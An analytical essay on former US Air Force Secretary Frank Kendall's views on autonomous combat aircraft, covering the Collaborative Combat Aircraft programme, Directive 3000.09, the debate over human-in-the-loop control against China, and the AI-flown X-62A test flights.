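# Frank Kendall on AI, human control and autonomous combat aircraft

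## Kendall's role, the combat drone programme and US policy on autonomous weapons

Frank Kendall was US Secretary of the Air Force, the civilian head of the Air Force and the Space Force, from July 2021 to January 2025. In that post he launched the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), a semi-autonomous armed drone that flies under the direction of a crewed fighter. He also argued in public about how much of the decision to kill could pass to machines, and he wrote about the subject again in his 2026 book, *Lethal Autonomy*.

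The dispute is over autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. Kendall does not want to ban them. He thinks that human decisions are too slow for a war with China, that people can come to trust an AI pilot based on its performance, and that people should be legally accountable for what the weapons do. US policy already permits much of this, which often surprises newcomers to the debate.

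### From a missile battery to the Pentagon

Kendall graduated from the US Military Academy at West Point in 1971, earned a master's degree in aerospace engineering a year later and spent eleven years as an active-duty Army officer, some of them in Germany. Most of the later career described in his official U.S. Air Force biography, *Frank Kendall*, concerned weapons. He worked on missile defence for the Army in Alabama, oversaw strategic defence and then tactical warfare programmes at the Pentagon, and was vice president for engineering at the defence contractor Raytheon from 1994 to 1996. From 2012 to 2017 he was Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer.

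Kendall is also a lawyer. He earned a law degree from Georgetown in 2004, did human rights work, mostly unpaid, and served on the boards of Amnesty International USA and the Center for Victims of Torture. Both sides of this unusual background show in how he talks about autonomous weapons, as he asks whether a weapon will win and then who is accountable when it kills the wrong people.

Kendall's favourite illustration of machine decisions comes from 1975, when he was serving in Europe with a Hawk battery, a unit that fires guided missiles at aircraft. The console in his command post had a switch with an "automatic" setting, which would have let the battery's radars and missiles shoot down aircraft on their own. "We never, ever put that switch on automatic," he said about a week before he left office, at an event at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank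 (CSIS, *A Conversation with Secretary of the Air Force Frank Kendall*, transcript, 2025). He doubted that anyone had done so since, except perhaps in Ukraine.

Kendall told the story to show that the problem "isn't new". He is right, because for half a century armies have had the technical means to let a machine fire. But the officers in the story chose not to use those means, and he did not explain why. Better software would resolve their objection if they doubted that the machine could tell a friendly aircraft from an enemy one, but not if they thought a person ought to decide.

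### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft

Kendall ordered the CCA in the autumn of 2021, a few months into the job. He said the Air Force was "committed to fielding these in scale" as part of the regular force, not just testing them. In January 2025, the CCA was the only specific achievement he named from his time in office, and he expected "more than a couple hundred" to be in service within a few years.

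The pilot of the crewed fighter manages the formation while software flies the drones. Kendall wanted designers to spread capabilities across the formation so that no aircraft had to carry everything. One drone might carry extra sensors, for example, and another extra missiles. He thought crewed fighters would lead such formations for the foreseeable future. He responded to suggestions that the United States stop designing crewed fighters by saying "I don't think we're quite there yet", though he added that the Air Force would find it painful to let go of the pilot's role.

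All of this depends on a radio link, which an enemy will try to jam. Kendall saw a continuing need for "reliable communications and command and control" between the fighter and its drones. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for US lawmakers, gives the usual military case for autonomous weapons, which is that they could operate where communications are poor or absent. More effective jamming makes it more tempting to let the drone choose its own targets.

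General Atomics, an established drone maker, and Anduril, a younger defence technology firm, build the first batch, which the Air Force calls Increment 1. Losey (2025) reported in *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests* that Anduril's prototype, the YFQ-44A, made its first test flight by the end of October 2025, and that the company stressed the aircraft had flown semi-autonomously.

In June 2026 the Air Force awarded its first CCA production contracts to General Atomics and Anduril (Scanlon (2026), *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*). It also chose six companies to supply the mission autonomy software (Ryan (2026), *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*). By the end of July, Anduril's first Ohio-built Fury had left the production line and General Atomics had begun manufacturing its competing FQ-42A (Ryan (2026), *Air Force CCA Aircraft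 Move Into Early Production*). Anduril says its line can build up to 150 aircraft a year (The Jerusalem Post, *US Air Force awards production contracts to Anduril for drone wingmen*). At that rate Anduril alone could build Kendall's couple of hundred in well under two years, if Congress funds them.

The Pentagon's plans now extend far beyond one Air Force programme. In late 2025 it set up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which serves all the armed services, with a budget of $225 million. For fiscal year 2027 it asked for roughly $54 billion, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. In December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the memo set deadlines for organising the command two months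 after Hegseth's proposal.

### In the loop and on the loop

"Human in the loop" means that a person must approve each use of force before it happens. A pilot who selects an enemy aircraft and launches a missile at it is in the loop, even though the missile then steers itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) places such "fire and forget" missiles in this category.

"Human supervision", or "human on the loop", means the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The Patriot and Aegis air defence systems have long had fully automated modes for threats too fast or too numerous for people to respond to in time, as Breaking Defense's *When AI makes a fatal mistake, who's to blame?* (2024) points out. Kendall's Hawk battery would have been another example when set to "automatic" with a crew watching the console.

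US policy counts a weapon that selects and attacks its own targets as autonomous, even if a person can stop it. The weapons Kendall has in mind when he speaks of supervision are therefore autonomous by the Pentagon's own definition. He is not alone in expecting them. In 2023 officials still insisted that humans would always be in control, but the experts cited in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) expected faster machines to push people into supervisory roles.

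### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012, when Kendall was its chief weapons buyer, and revised it in January 2023, when he was running the Air Force. The central rule in the revised text, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), is that designers must build these weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. The glossary defines about thirteen terms but has no entry for what makes a level of judgment appropriate.

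The directive is much more specific about procedure. An autonomous weapon normally needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. Three senior officials must agree each time: the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and an under secretary responsible for research or acquisition, depending on the stage. They must verify, among other things, that the weapon can complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, and that it will otherwise break off or prompt the operator for more input. Lawyers must also review the weapon, and testers must try it under realistic conditions against an adaptive opponent.

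Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review. So are supervised autonomous weapons that protect a staffed base or a crewed vessel from sudden or massed attack, as long as they target equipment and not people. A Hawk battery on "automatic" might well have qualified for this exemption. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any such waiver within 30 days and give its reasons, according to the summary of the law in AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

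The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons matters a lot for the CCA. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets, or a "specific target group", that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a model of aircraft. Suppose a fighter pilot singles out four approaching jets and orders the drones to attack them. The drones may track the four, rank them and time the shots, and the system remains semi-autonomous. An order to shoot down any fighter of a certain model that enters a stretch of sky might not feel very different to the pilot, but the drones would then be selecting the targets, and the Pentagon would have to put the system through senior review.

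Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each shot. The Congressional Research Service notes that, "contrary to a number of news reports", US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. In June 2026, a Defense Department official claimed in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", but the directive's text does not support that.

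Kendall's wording is also stronger than the directive's. In 2024 he told Breaking Defense that US policy was "to have meaningful human control of the application of force", but conceded that this left "a lot of gray space" about how certain one must be before firing. "Meaningful human control" comes from the international debate and has no agreed definition. The directive uses the word "judgment", and a commander can exercise judgment in deciding to launch a weapon without controlling every attack it then makes.

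The 2023 revision kept the central rule but changed other provisions. It required the use of AI in weapons to follow ethical principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020, under which AI must be traceable and reliable and people must be able to switch it off. It also created a working group to advise the officials who conduct the reviews. Autonomous cyber weapons stayed outside the directive, as Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, confirmed in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

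Accounts of the revision's practical effect differ. In remarks to Breaking Defense (2023), Horowitz presented it as adding senior-level review, but the same outlet later described it as a way to streamline approvals. There is little experience with the review to settle the question. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review, and in late 2023 a spokeswoman would not tell Bajak whether a review was under way.

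### The 2026 revision

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered another update to the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, and called for a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The yearly review is the only definite change, and Bondar and Mande note that the directive has never had a fixed schedule before. The memorandum favours "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also requires rigorous testing and systems that people can monitor and correct, so a drafter could cite it to support either looser or tighter rules.

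Bondar and Mande want the Pentagon to use the occasion to widen the definition of an autonomous weapon. They argue that the lethal decision is increasingly made in the software that fuses sensor data and assigns targets, rather than in the drone or missile that people tend to picture. CSIS's proposed definition would cover any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it runs inside a munition or commands one from elsewhere. A program that assigned targets to a formation of CCAs could then fall under the directive in its own right.

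Others worry more about haste. In a letter to Hegseth a week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned that weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident so that the host country would close its bases to US forces. Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, told NOTUS that he was less concerned because he trusts the military to want weapons that work. He would rather see Congress write the human role into law.

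The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", which would write the directive's vague standard into law. A House bill from two Democrats and a Republican appears to go further. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reported in July that the bill would subject any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", with an exemption for missile defence. For the first five years, commanders would also have to check AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI. The "or" in the main requirement may make oversight alone enough, in which case a weapon that fires by itself while a person watches could comply.

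## Why Kendall says human decisions are too slow against China

Kendall's argument against making a person approve each shot has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Time decides who wins in combat.
2. Machines make decisions faster than people.
3. China will not hold its machines back.
4. A force that requires human approval for each shot will therefore lose.

The argument depends heavily on the third premise. If Chinese pilots also had to approve each shot, both sides would be equally slow, and requiring approval would not put the United States at a disadvantage. Michael Saxon stated this condition in a 2015 version of the argument, which he and a co-author repeated in 2025 on an Army War College website. He wrote that on a battlefield where at least one side has chosen full machine autonomy, forces that keep humans in the decision might find their machines "hopelessly outmaneuvered and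 quickly destroyed".

### From a 2016 warning to a 2026 book

Kendall made this argument years before he ran the Air Force. In August 2016, as the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, he told an Army conference about an Israeli experiment in which a tank detected incoming fire, turned its turret and aimed at the source, then waited for a soldier to pull the trigger. "It would take nothing to automate firing back, nothing," he said, according to Breaking Defense's *Should US Unleash War Robots?* (2016). He expected other countries to automate return fire and feared that the United States would be at a "fundamental disadvantage" if it did not.

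Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, thought people and machines together would make better decisions than machines alone. Kendall accepted that Work might be right for the time being, but doubted it would last because computers kept improving. Work agreed with him about the threat, and had warned that March of a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are". *No plans for killer US military robots... yet* (2016) quotes the warning.

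Kendall also said an adversary might be faster because an army that worries less about killing civilians can "make decisions more quickly". Dropping human approval would therefore close only part of the gap he described. A drone that must be nearly certain of its target will often fire later than one that can fire with less certainty, even if no human is involved on either side.

Kendall made the argument most bluntly on 2 December 2023 at the Reagan National Defense Forum, an annual meeting of officials, lawmakers and defence executives. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success* reports that he called time "the critical parameter on the battlefield" and added, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." He allowed for human supervisors who "watch over what the AI is doing", but said that "if you try to intervene you are going to lose", which leaves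 them little to do during the fight. At another session, General David Allvin, then the Air Force chief of staff, also stressed speed, but he wanted algorithms to free analysts for "what only humans can do which is make that human decision".

In July 2024 Kendall told Breaking Defense that adversaries "won't be bothered by this at all", meaning the legal and ethical limits that worried Americans. He predicted that they would relax whatever constraints they had as the fighting got harder. American commanders who were losing a battle would feel the same pressure. Kendall promised that the United States would keep meaningful human control, but did not explain what would make those commanders keep it.

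That December the Department of the Air Force (2024) sent Congress *The Department of the Air Force in 2050*, which Kendall wrote largely by himself. He compared giving AI more authority to giving more responsibility to an employee whose work has improved. The alternative, he wrote, was to "fall behind adversaries who adapt more quickly". He also forecast that in areas such as cyber and electronic warfare, where events already move too fast for people to follow, AI would make crucial decisions "with no possibility of human intervention". He asked that autonomous weapons in general be reliable and lawful.

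Kendall presented the report at CSIS in January 2025 and said that decisions would come at machine speed and that "humans will have to oversee". The transcript dates this to 2025, but the U.S. Air Force's *Kendall offers vision for the Air Force, Space Force of 2050* gives the year as 2050, which fits the subject of the talk. Kendall said that fractions of a second already matter to pilots. He also passed on an observation from General Charles Brown, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that when too much happens at once, even the best pilots fall back on a few basic tasks because they cannot take in the rest.

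In 2023 Kendall thought the United States was ahead of China in military AI by a shrinking margin. By March 2026 he was less confident, saying in ChinaTalk's *Iran and the DIB with SecAF Frank Kendall* that the two countries were "close to each other" in the race to automate their forces and that he "couldn't say we were winning". In 2016 and 2024 he had worried that adversaries would be ruthless, but in 2026 he feared that China would be "more open-minded than we are" and reorganise its forces sooner. This claim is easier to defend, since China could move faster in this sense without breaking any law of war.

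Kendall's use of "in the loop" in the same interview is hard to reconcile with his 2023 remark. The AI company Anthropic had wanted its Pentagon contract to rule out fully autonomous killing with no human in the loop, and Kendall said existing laws and policies already prohibited it. But Directive 3000.09 does not prohibit killing without a human in the loop if the phrase means that a person approves each shot. He may have meant only that some human must be involved somewhere in the process, but his 2023 remark that "you will lose" makes sense only if a person has to approve each shot.

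Faster decisions are one part of Kendall's approach to China. In the 2010s Work sought a "third offset strategy", a leap in technology that would restore the American lead, and settled on robotics. Kendall objected that "that doesn't tell you what to build". He and a small team, which included the head of the Pentagon research agency DARPA, came up with "range, quantity at cost, and autonomy". US forces would fight from farther away, with more automation and with weapons cheap enough to buy in large numbers. The three go together because a few pilots cannot steer many distant aircraft by hand. Kendall still stood by the formula in 2026 and said that the book *Lethal Autonomy* works out what to build in each domain. When the book came out, he warned that the United States could be left behind, according to the Washington Examiner's *Unmanned tanks, planes, battleships, and more*.

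### An illustration with two jets

Whether a human decision is too slow depends partly on how far apart the aircraft are. In a hypothetical engagement, two jets flying straight at each other at 550 mph each close at 1,100 mph, or about 490 metres a second. They would take about 80 seconds to close a gap of 40 km, but only about 0.6 seconds to close the last 1,000 feet.

At 1,000 feet Kendall is plainly right. Nobody can look at a display, judge what it shows and approve a shot in 0.6 seconds.

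At 40 km, a pilot who takes five seconds to approve a shot uses about 6 per cent of the available time. The delay still matters, because missiles are much faster than jets. Suppose both sides have missiles that average 1,000 metres a second, and that one side's machine fires immediately while the other side's pilot takes five seconds. The machine's missile arrives after about 32 seconds and the pilot's about three seconds later. The pilot therefore fires about 27 seconds before being hit. Three seconds might decide the fight, for example if the pilot's missile needs guidance from the launching aircraft for most of its flight. But that makes the delay a handicap, not the certain defeat Kendall describes when he says "you will lose".

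The argument gets stronger as the number of targets grows. If sixteen enemy drones approach and the pilot takes five seconds to approve each shot, the approvals take up the full 80 seconds. A pilot leading a formation of CCAs could easily face this. However, the pilot could select all sixteen targets as a group and approve the attack once, and US policy would still class the CCAs as semi-autonomous.

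This assumes the pilot sees the enemy at 40 km. The pilot might not see a stealthy aircraft until it is 5 km away, which leaves about ten seconds. The speed argument is therefore strongest at short range, against missiles and against surprise. It is much weaker when the two sides see each other from far away and a person has time to choose a group of targets in advance.

### Would China hold its machines back?

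Kendall's premise about China mixes a claim about what China can build with a claim about how much autonomy its commanders would give the machines. There is better evidence for the first claim.

*The Race to Amass the Most Drones Will Only Bring Us Closer* (Klare, 2023) quotes the Pentagon's 2022 report on the Chinese military. The report describes Chinese developers as interested in moving drones from intelligence and electronic warfare into "both air-to-air and air-to-ground combat", with a lot of work on swarms. Michael Klare, a defence writer and critic of the Pentagon's drone plans, adds that China regularly flies advanced drones in large exercises around Taiwan. He also notes that the Pentagon seldom reveals its sources, so outsiders cannot easily tell how far ahead or behind China is. Kendall said at CSIS that China was building a military to seize Taiwan and to defeat the United States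 if it tried to intervene. A country with that aim has a strong motive to automate, but it might still want its officers to approve attacks.

David Deptula goes further in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), where he writes that current evidence shows China is not inclined to follow international humanitarian law. Deptula commanded the force that policed the no-fly zone over northern Iraq in 1998 and 1999 and now works at the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank. His evidence is a United Nations finding of serious human rights violations in Xinjiang. That finding is a good reason to distrust the Chinese government, but it concerns how the government treats people under its own rule and is not direct evidence of how its air force would use a drone.

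China's official position is only slightly more restrictive than Kendall's remarks suggest. In 2018 it told UN talks in Geneva that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. It defined these weapons so narrowly that the ban would have covered only those nobody could stop once they had started. China could still have used a drone that chose and attacked its own targets, as long as someone could shut it off. Seven years later the UN talks still had no agreed definition, according to UN Geneva (2025).

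Kendall could reply that a military planner has to prepare for the worse case. Early in his time as Air Force secretary, he had headquarters staff put stickers on their computers with the message that war with China or Russia was "not unlikely", and said that even a probability of 5 or 10 per cent had to be taken seriously. The same reasoning applies to a modest chance that China would let its machines fire freely. But Chinese planners can reason the same way when they read that an American Air Force secretary thinks a human in the loop means defeat, so each side may loosen its controls because it expects the other to do so.

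### What happens if both sides speed up

Deptula makes the best humanitarian case for speed. He argues that the side that moves faster through the "kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to checking the result of an attack) reaches its objectives sooner, which shortens the war and reduces casualties on both sides. He thinks opting out of autonomous weapons would be like giving up modern combat aircraft. Kendall's argument leaves out another of Deptula's points, that uncrewed aircraft can usually stay over an area longer than crewed ones, so autonomy can sometimes give commanders all the time they need to be sure of a target.

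T.X. Hammes, a research fellow at the National Defense University, argues in *Autonomous Weapons are the Moral Choice* (2023) that it is "morally imperative" for democracies to develop autonomous weapons and, if necessary, use them. He was writing in support of a speech by Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, who wanted large numbers of these weapons because they cost less and put fewer people in danger.

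Klare criticizes the same speech. He expects China to match American drones with its own, so that neither side wins quickly and both suffer enormous losses. Swarms would overwhelm human commanders, and the losing side would be more tempted to use nuclear weapons. He cites a 2022 war game at the Center for a New American Security in which the team playing China detonated a nuclear weapon off Hawaii. Klare admits that the exercise did not specifically deal with autonomous weapons, so the link between drones and nuclear escalation is his inference.

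Kendall's own assumptions support the first step of this argument. In the 2050 report, he assumed that rivals would soon copy any advance in computing or sensing, leaving only "a temporary military advantage". If that also holds for the software that flies drones, the United States and China will end up about equally fast, and leaders on both sides will have less time to stop a battle that is going wrong. Deptula acknowledges the risk of an arms race but doubts that treaties would reduce it. He would rather rely on deterrence and on confidence-building measures such as sound testing.

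### Can a supervisor still intervene?

Supervision is the part of human control that Kendall wants to keep. *Hands on the Trigger*, an April 2026 report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that supervision turns into rubber-stamping when machines move quickly, because people under time pressure trust the machine more and check it less.

Its main evidence is two incidents from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in which American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft. In the first, which destroyed a British Tornado, the operator had less than ten seconds. The Army then put the launchers on standby so that a person would have to act before a missile could fire. Later, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, and the system fired at another friendly aircraft on its own. The Tornado case supports the argument about speed, but the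 second incident was more a failure of training and design, since the officer did not know or had forgotten what the order would do.

The group wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, and urgent defensive systems would be exempt. The group says people need at least about three seconds to gain even a minimal understanding of a situation, and that they gain little after about seven. One of the two studies it cites for this tested drivers taking over from automated cars, a task quite different from air combat. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the group's own claim that human control becomes meaningless when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less.

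Even so, a five-second delay would matter little in the 40 km example. The group quotes Paul Scharre, a researcher on autonomous weapons, who thinks that in many cases a person could authorise targets "without sacrificing much in the way of a time delay". The group and Kendall agree that a supervisor can rarely step in once a fast engagement has begun, but the group concludes that a person should approve the attack first, and Kendall that the machine should go ahead.

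An approval given in seconds may be supervision in name only. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, from the Lieber Institute, West Point's centre for the law of war, calls it "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". On this view, the human judgment that matters has to come earlier, when a commander decides where a weapon may operate and what it may attack.

Three Army leaders had made a similar argument in 2016, answering Kendall directly after his speech. Deptula, Klare and Americans for Responsible Innovation do not mention him, and Hammes was responding to Hicks. Patrick Murphy, the Army's second-ranking civilian, said the Army would not compromise on protecting civilians, whatever its enemies did. General Dennis Via said the rules of war still applied. General David Perkins, who ran the Army's training command, pointed out that an artillery shell is already "autonomous" once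 it has left the gun, because nobody can call it back if a school bus drives into its path. He said the Army would put weapons with much more autonomy through the same checks before using them, though he conceded the process was lengthy.

Perkins's comparison offers Kendall a way to keep human judgment without slowing each shot. But a shell soon lands at a point that someone has chosen, whereas a combat drone may search a wide area for much longer. The longer it searches, the more likely the situation is to have changed since the commander decided.

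## The X-62A flight and Kendall's test for trusting an AI pilot

The longer a drone flies without a person approving its attacks, the more its commander has to rely on the software. Kendall thinks people can learn to rely on it as they would on a good pilot, by watching it perform. His main evidence is the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that AI software can fly. He rode in it on 2 May 2024 during a mock dogfight with a crewed fighter. Two years later he proposed a general test, under which an AI should decide whom to kill once it is better at deciding than a person. The flight showed that software can handle a fighter well, but it provided very little evidence about whether software can choose whom to kill.

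### How software flies the X-62A

The X-62A was originally a two-seat F-16D, according to The Aviationist's *AF Secretary Kendall Flies In AI-Controlled X-62 VISTA at Edwards AFB* (2024). Its flight controls can imitate other aircraft, so the Air Force Test Pilot School used it to show students how different jets handle. That ability also made it convenient for testing AI. Que Harris, Lockheed Martin's lead flight controls engineer for the X-62A, explains in The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* that the AI sends commands to the real jet as if it were still flying the simulated one.

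The AI has the same controls as a human pilot: stick, rudder and throttle. Neither moves the wing and tail surfaces directly. Engineers made the F-16 unstable so that it could manoeuvre better, and a flight computer translates the pilot's inputs into movements that keep it in the air. This description comes from *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025) by Gregory Search, an Air Force test pilot who works on uncrewed aircraft.

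A common way to train such software is reinforcement learning. The program tries manoeuvres in a simulator, gains points for good results and loses them for bad ones, and gradually learns to choose manoeuvres that score well. Before any flight, the teams tested the software in simulation, first without real hardware and then with it. Copp (2024), in *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard*, reported for the Associated Press that after flying they fed the flight data back into the simulator for more training. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told her that "it's all guesswork" until you fly.

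The X-62A's AI has an easier job than a pilot in one respect, because it is given the opponent's data. A pilot has to find the enemy by eye, radar or infrared, all of which can mislead. The data sent to the AI may amount to fewer than 100 values, whereas real sensors can produce megabits every second. Search notes that the aircraft does not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents, and that it flies only air combat missions.

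### The first dogfight with a crewed fighter

DARPA began with simulated dogfights in 2020, in which AI pilots went undefeated against a military aviator. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) explains that DARPA chose dogfighting because human pilots also have to master the basic close-range manoeuvres before they escort other aircraft or attack air defences.

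The X-62A then made 21 test flights for the programme between December 2022 and September 2023. In September it fought a crewed F-16 for the first time. The AI flew defensive manoeuvres first, then offensive ones, including nose-to-nose passes in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph, according to Edwards Air Force Base. Two pilots sat in the X-62A ready to take over, but DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports that they never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. The X-62A also had code known as "safety trips" to keep the AI within its flight limits and prevent collisions.

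The AI broke none of the training rules, but officials would not say who won. In Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024), Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, said the purpose was to show that his team could test such software safely. Colonel James Valpiani, who ran the test pilot school, said he would trust an AI that achieved its objectives in the dogfight while following the safety and ethical norms that human pilots learn.

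Kendall had been more open in December 2023, when he said that in DARPA's tests of crewed against uncrewed fighters "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He attributed this to reaction time, which he put at a few tenths of a second for the best pilot and a microsecond for the AI. But if those tests also gave the AI its opponent's exact position, it had a second advantage. Officials withheld the win rates on national security grounds, so outsiders cannot tell how much each advantage contributed.

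### Kendall's flight and what he said about it

Kendall, then 75, sat in the front seat with a safety pilot behind him. The Air Force let Copp's news agency and NBC watch the flight, which lasted an hour, according to Copp. The jet flew at more than 550 mph, subjected Kendall to five times the force of gravity and came within 1,000 feet of a crewed F-16.

The Air Force gave two accounts of how much the AI did. 412th Test Wing's *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* (2024), published the next day, says that neither man touched the controls during the entire flight. A revised version, Hatch and Kozaitis's *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB*, says only that they left the controls alone "throughout several test runs". The narrower claim is safer to repeat. The first account also describes the flight as a series of test points,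 each part of a dogfight, so it was not one continuous fight.

The best-known remark from that day is Copp's paraphrase that Kendall had seen enough to trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons in war. The news video description in Kurator's *New AI-powered fighter jet took Air Force chief for an historic ride* also paraphrases him, as trusting the AI "to fire weapons". An AI that decides whether to fire has far more power than one that fires at a target a person has chosen. Kendall's direct quotations in the two pieces do not show which he meant.

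Kendall's quoted remarks were mostly about the race with China and other rivals. "It's a security risk not to have it," he told Copp. He told the Air Force's writers that he had felt "no apprehension" and that the flight "reinforced my belief" that autonomous aviation was making progress. On video he talked about sacrificing some drones to draw enemy fire. Copp also paraphrased him as saying there would always be human oversight when weapons are used. This is consistent with trusting the AI to decide on a launch only if oversight means monitoring the AI rather than approving each shot.

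The flight tested whether the AI could manoeuvre hard near another aircraft without breaking safety limits. The AI faced one aircraft, already identified as its opponent, in a simulated fight without live weapons. It did not have to tell an enemy jet from an airliner or consider who might be on the ground. Kendall said this kind of AI automates particular decisions and is "very specific".

Humanitarian groups objected to letting AI go from flying aircraft to killing people. Copp quoted a warning from the International Committee of the Red Cross about "ceding life-and-death decisions to sensors and software", and reported that arms control experts feared AI might one day drop bombs on people without consulting a human. Task & Purpose's *An AI-piloted F-16 flew the Air Force’s top leader in a dogfight* recalled a joint appeal by the heads of the United Nations and the Red Cross in October 2023: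 "Human control must be retained in life and death decisions." These were general warnings, not comments on the X-62A. A fight between two military jets is also one of the least troubling cases for these groups, because it is unlikely to endanger civilians.

### "Let the AI do it"

In July 2026 Kendall discussed *Lethal Autonomy* with Deptula at an online event, the Mitchell Institute's *Autonomy and AI Assessment with Honorable Frank Kendall* (2026). Military Times quotes him as saying there that when the AI does "a better job of deciding who to kill than the person", people should "let the AI do it". He added, "But you got to be confident of that."

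Four months earlier he had told ChinaTalk that it was good to prevent "completely autonomous lethality with no human in the loop". He can hold both views if he thinks no AI has passed the test yet, or if he counts the people who write the machine's rules as the humans in the loop.

Kendall said the machine should start out better than a human at his or her best, not just better than one who is frightened or tired. To gain confidence in it, he would first have engineers verify that the software does exactly what they designed it to do and follows specific rules. Operators would then practise with it in cockpit simulators, where simulated enemies and friends appear on their sensors. The Air Force would record when operators overruled the machine and whether they needed to. This record is probably the most useful part of his plan, because it would show who was right when the operator and the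 machine disagreed.

Large exercises would come next. "You have to accumulate a basis for trust over time," Kendall said in Defense News (2026). He looked forward to seeing the Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Red Flag, the Air Force's main air combat exercise, but worried that the service would use early setbacks as an excuse to "retreat". Some setbacks will be ordinary problems with a new system, but others could show that the AI is not good enough. Kendall's test would be more convincing if he said beforehand which results would count against the AI.

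He said that in simulations, pilots with the drones were "beating the crap out of the guys without them" and losing no crewed fighters. These results are a strong argument for buying the drones, but they don't show how often the drones would have attacked the wrong aircraft. The same week, the Air Force announced that Anduril's drone had fired an inert AIM-120 air-to-air missile for the first time. That test doesn't show whether the drone can choose a target.

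### How much testing would be enough?

Flight tests alone cannot supply the confidence Kendall wants, because they would require too many trials. Suppose a good pilot picks the wrong target once in 1,000 decisions. An AI with an error rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of making no mistakes in *n* independent trials. If the AI were only as good as the pilot, this chance would fall below 5 per cent after about 3,000 trials. It would therefore take about 3,000 trials without an error to be reasonably sure that the AI was better.

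The X-62A's 21 flights without a rule violation fall far short of that. If each flight counts as one trial, they rule out only violation rates above about 13 per cent. That limit may be lower because each flight included several engagements. But engineers reprogrammed the software almost daily and changed more than 100,000 lines of code. They could also switch between versions in the air, so much of the record comes from versions that have since changed.

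Simulation can make up for a shortage of test flights. Kendall recalled that the X-62A's testers would run a million simulations overnight, adjust the software and fly again the next day. But the value of those simulations depends on the simulator's accuracy, and Hefron said the flights had revealed differences between simulation and reality. Those differences would probably matter more for identifying targets than for flying. Engineers know the physics of an F-16 well, but they have to guess how an enemy will disguise itself or what a damaged sensor will show.

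The Air Force's Project VENOM could narrow the gap. It is converting six more F-16s into test aircraft, and Search writes that the plan is to feed the AI data from ordinary fighter sensors. This would test whether the AI can work out where its opponent is, which the X-62A's software never had to do.

### Does skill at flying carry over to judgement?

Gray, the test pilot, makes the best case that it does. In a video about the DARPA tests, quoted by The War Zone, he said that dogfighting was only the first problem and that "every lesson we're learning applies to every task" for an autonomous system. He is right about methods, since a team that has learned to update and test AI safely in one task can use that knowledge in another. The AI's skill does not carry over so easily. A human pilot who flies with discipline may well be careful with weapons too, because both depend on character. Software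 that has learned to win dogfights has no such general trait.

Kendall's own example has this weakness. During his flight the jets had a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet. Whenever they sank to it, he said at the July event, the AI would "pop the airplane back up" and resume the manoeuvre. He concluded that it was already as good as the best pilots "at this at least". But the aircraft can measure its altitude exactly, while no instrument can measure whether a man beside a truck is a soldier.

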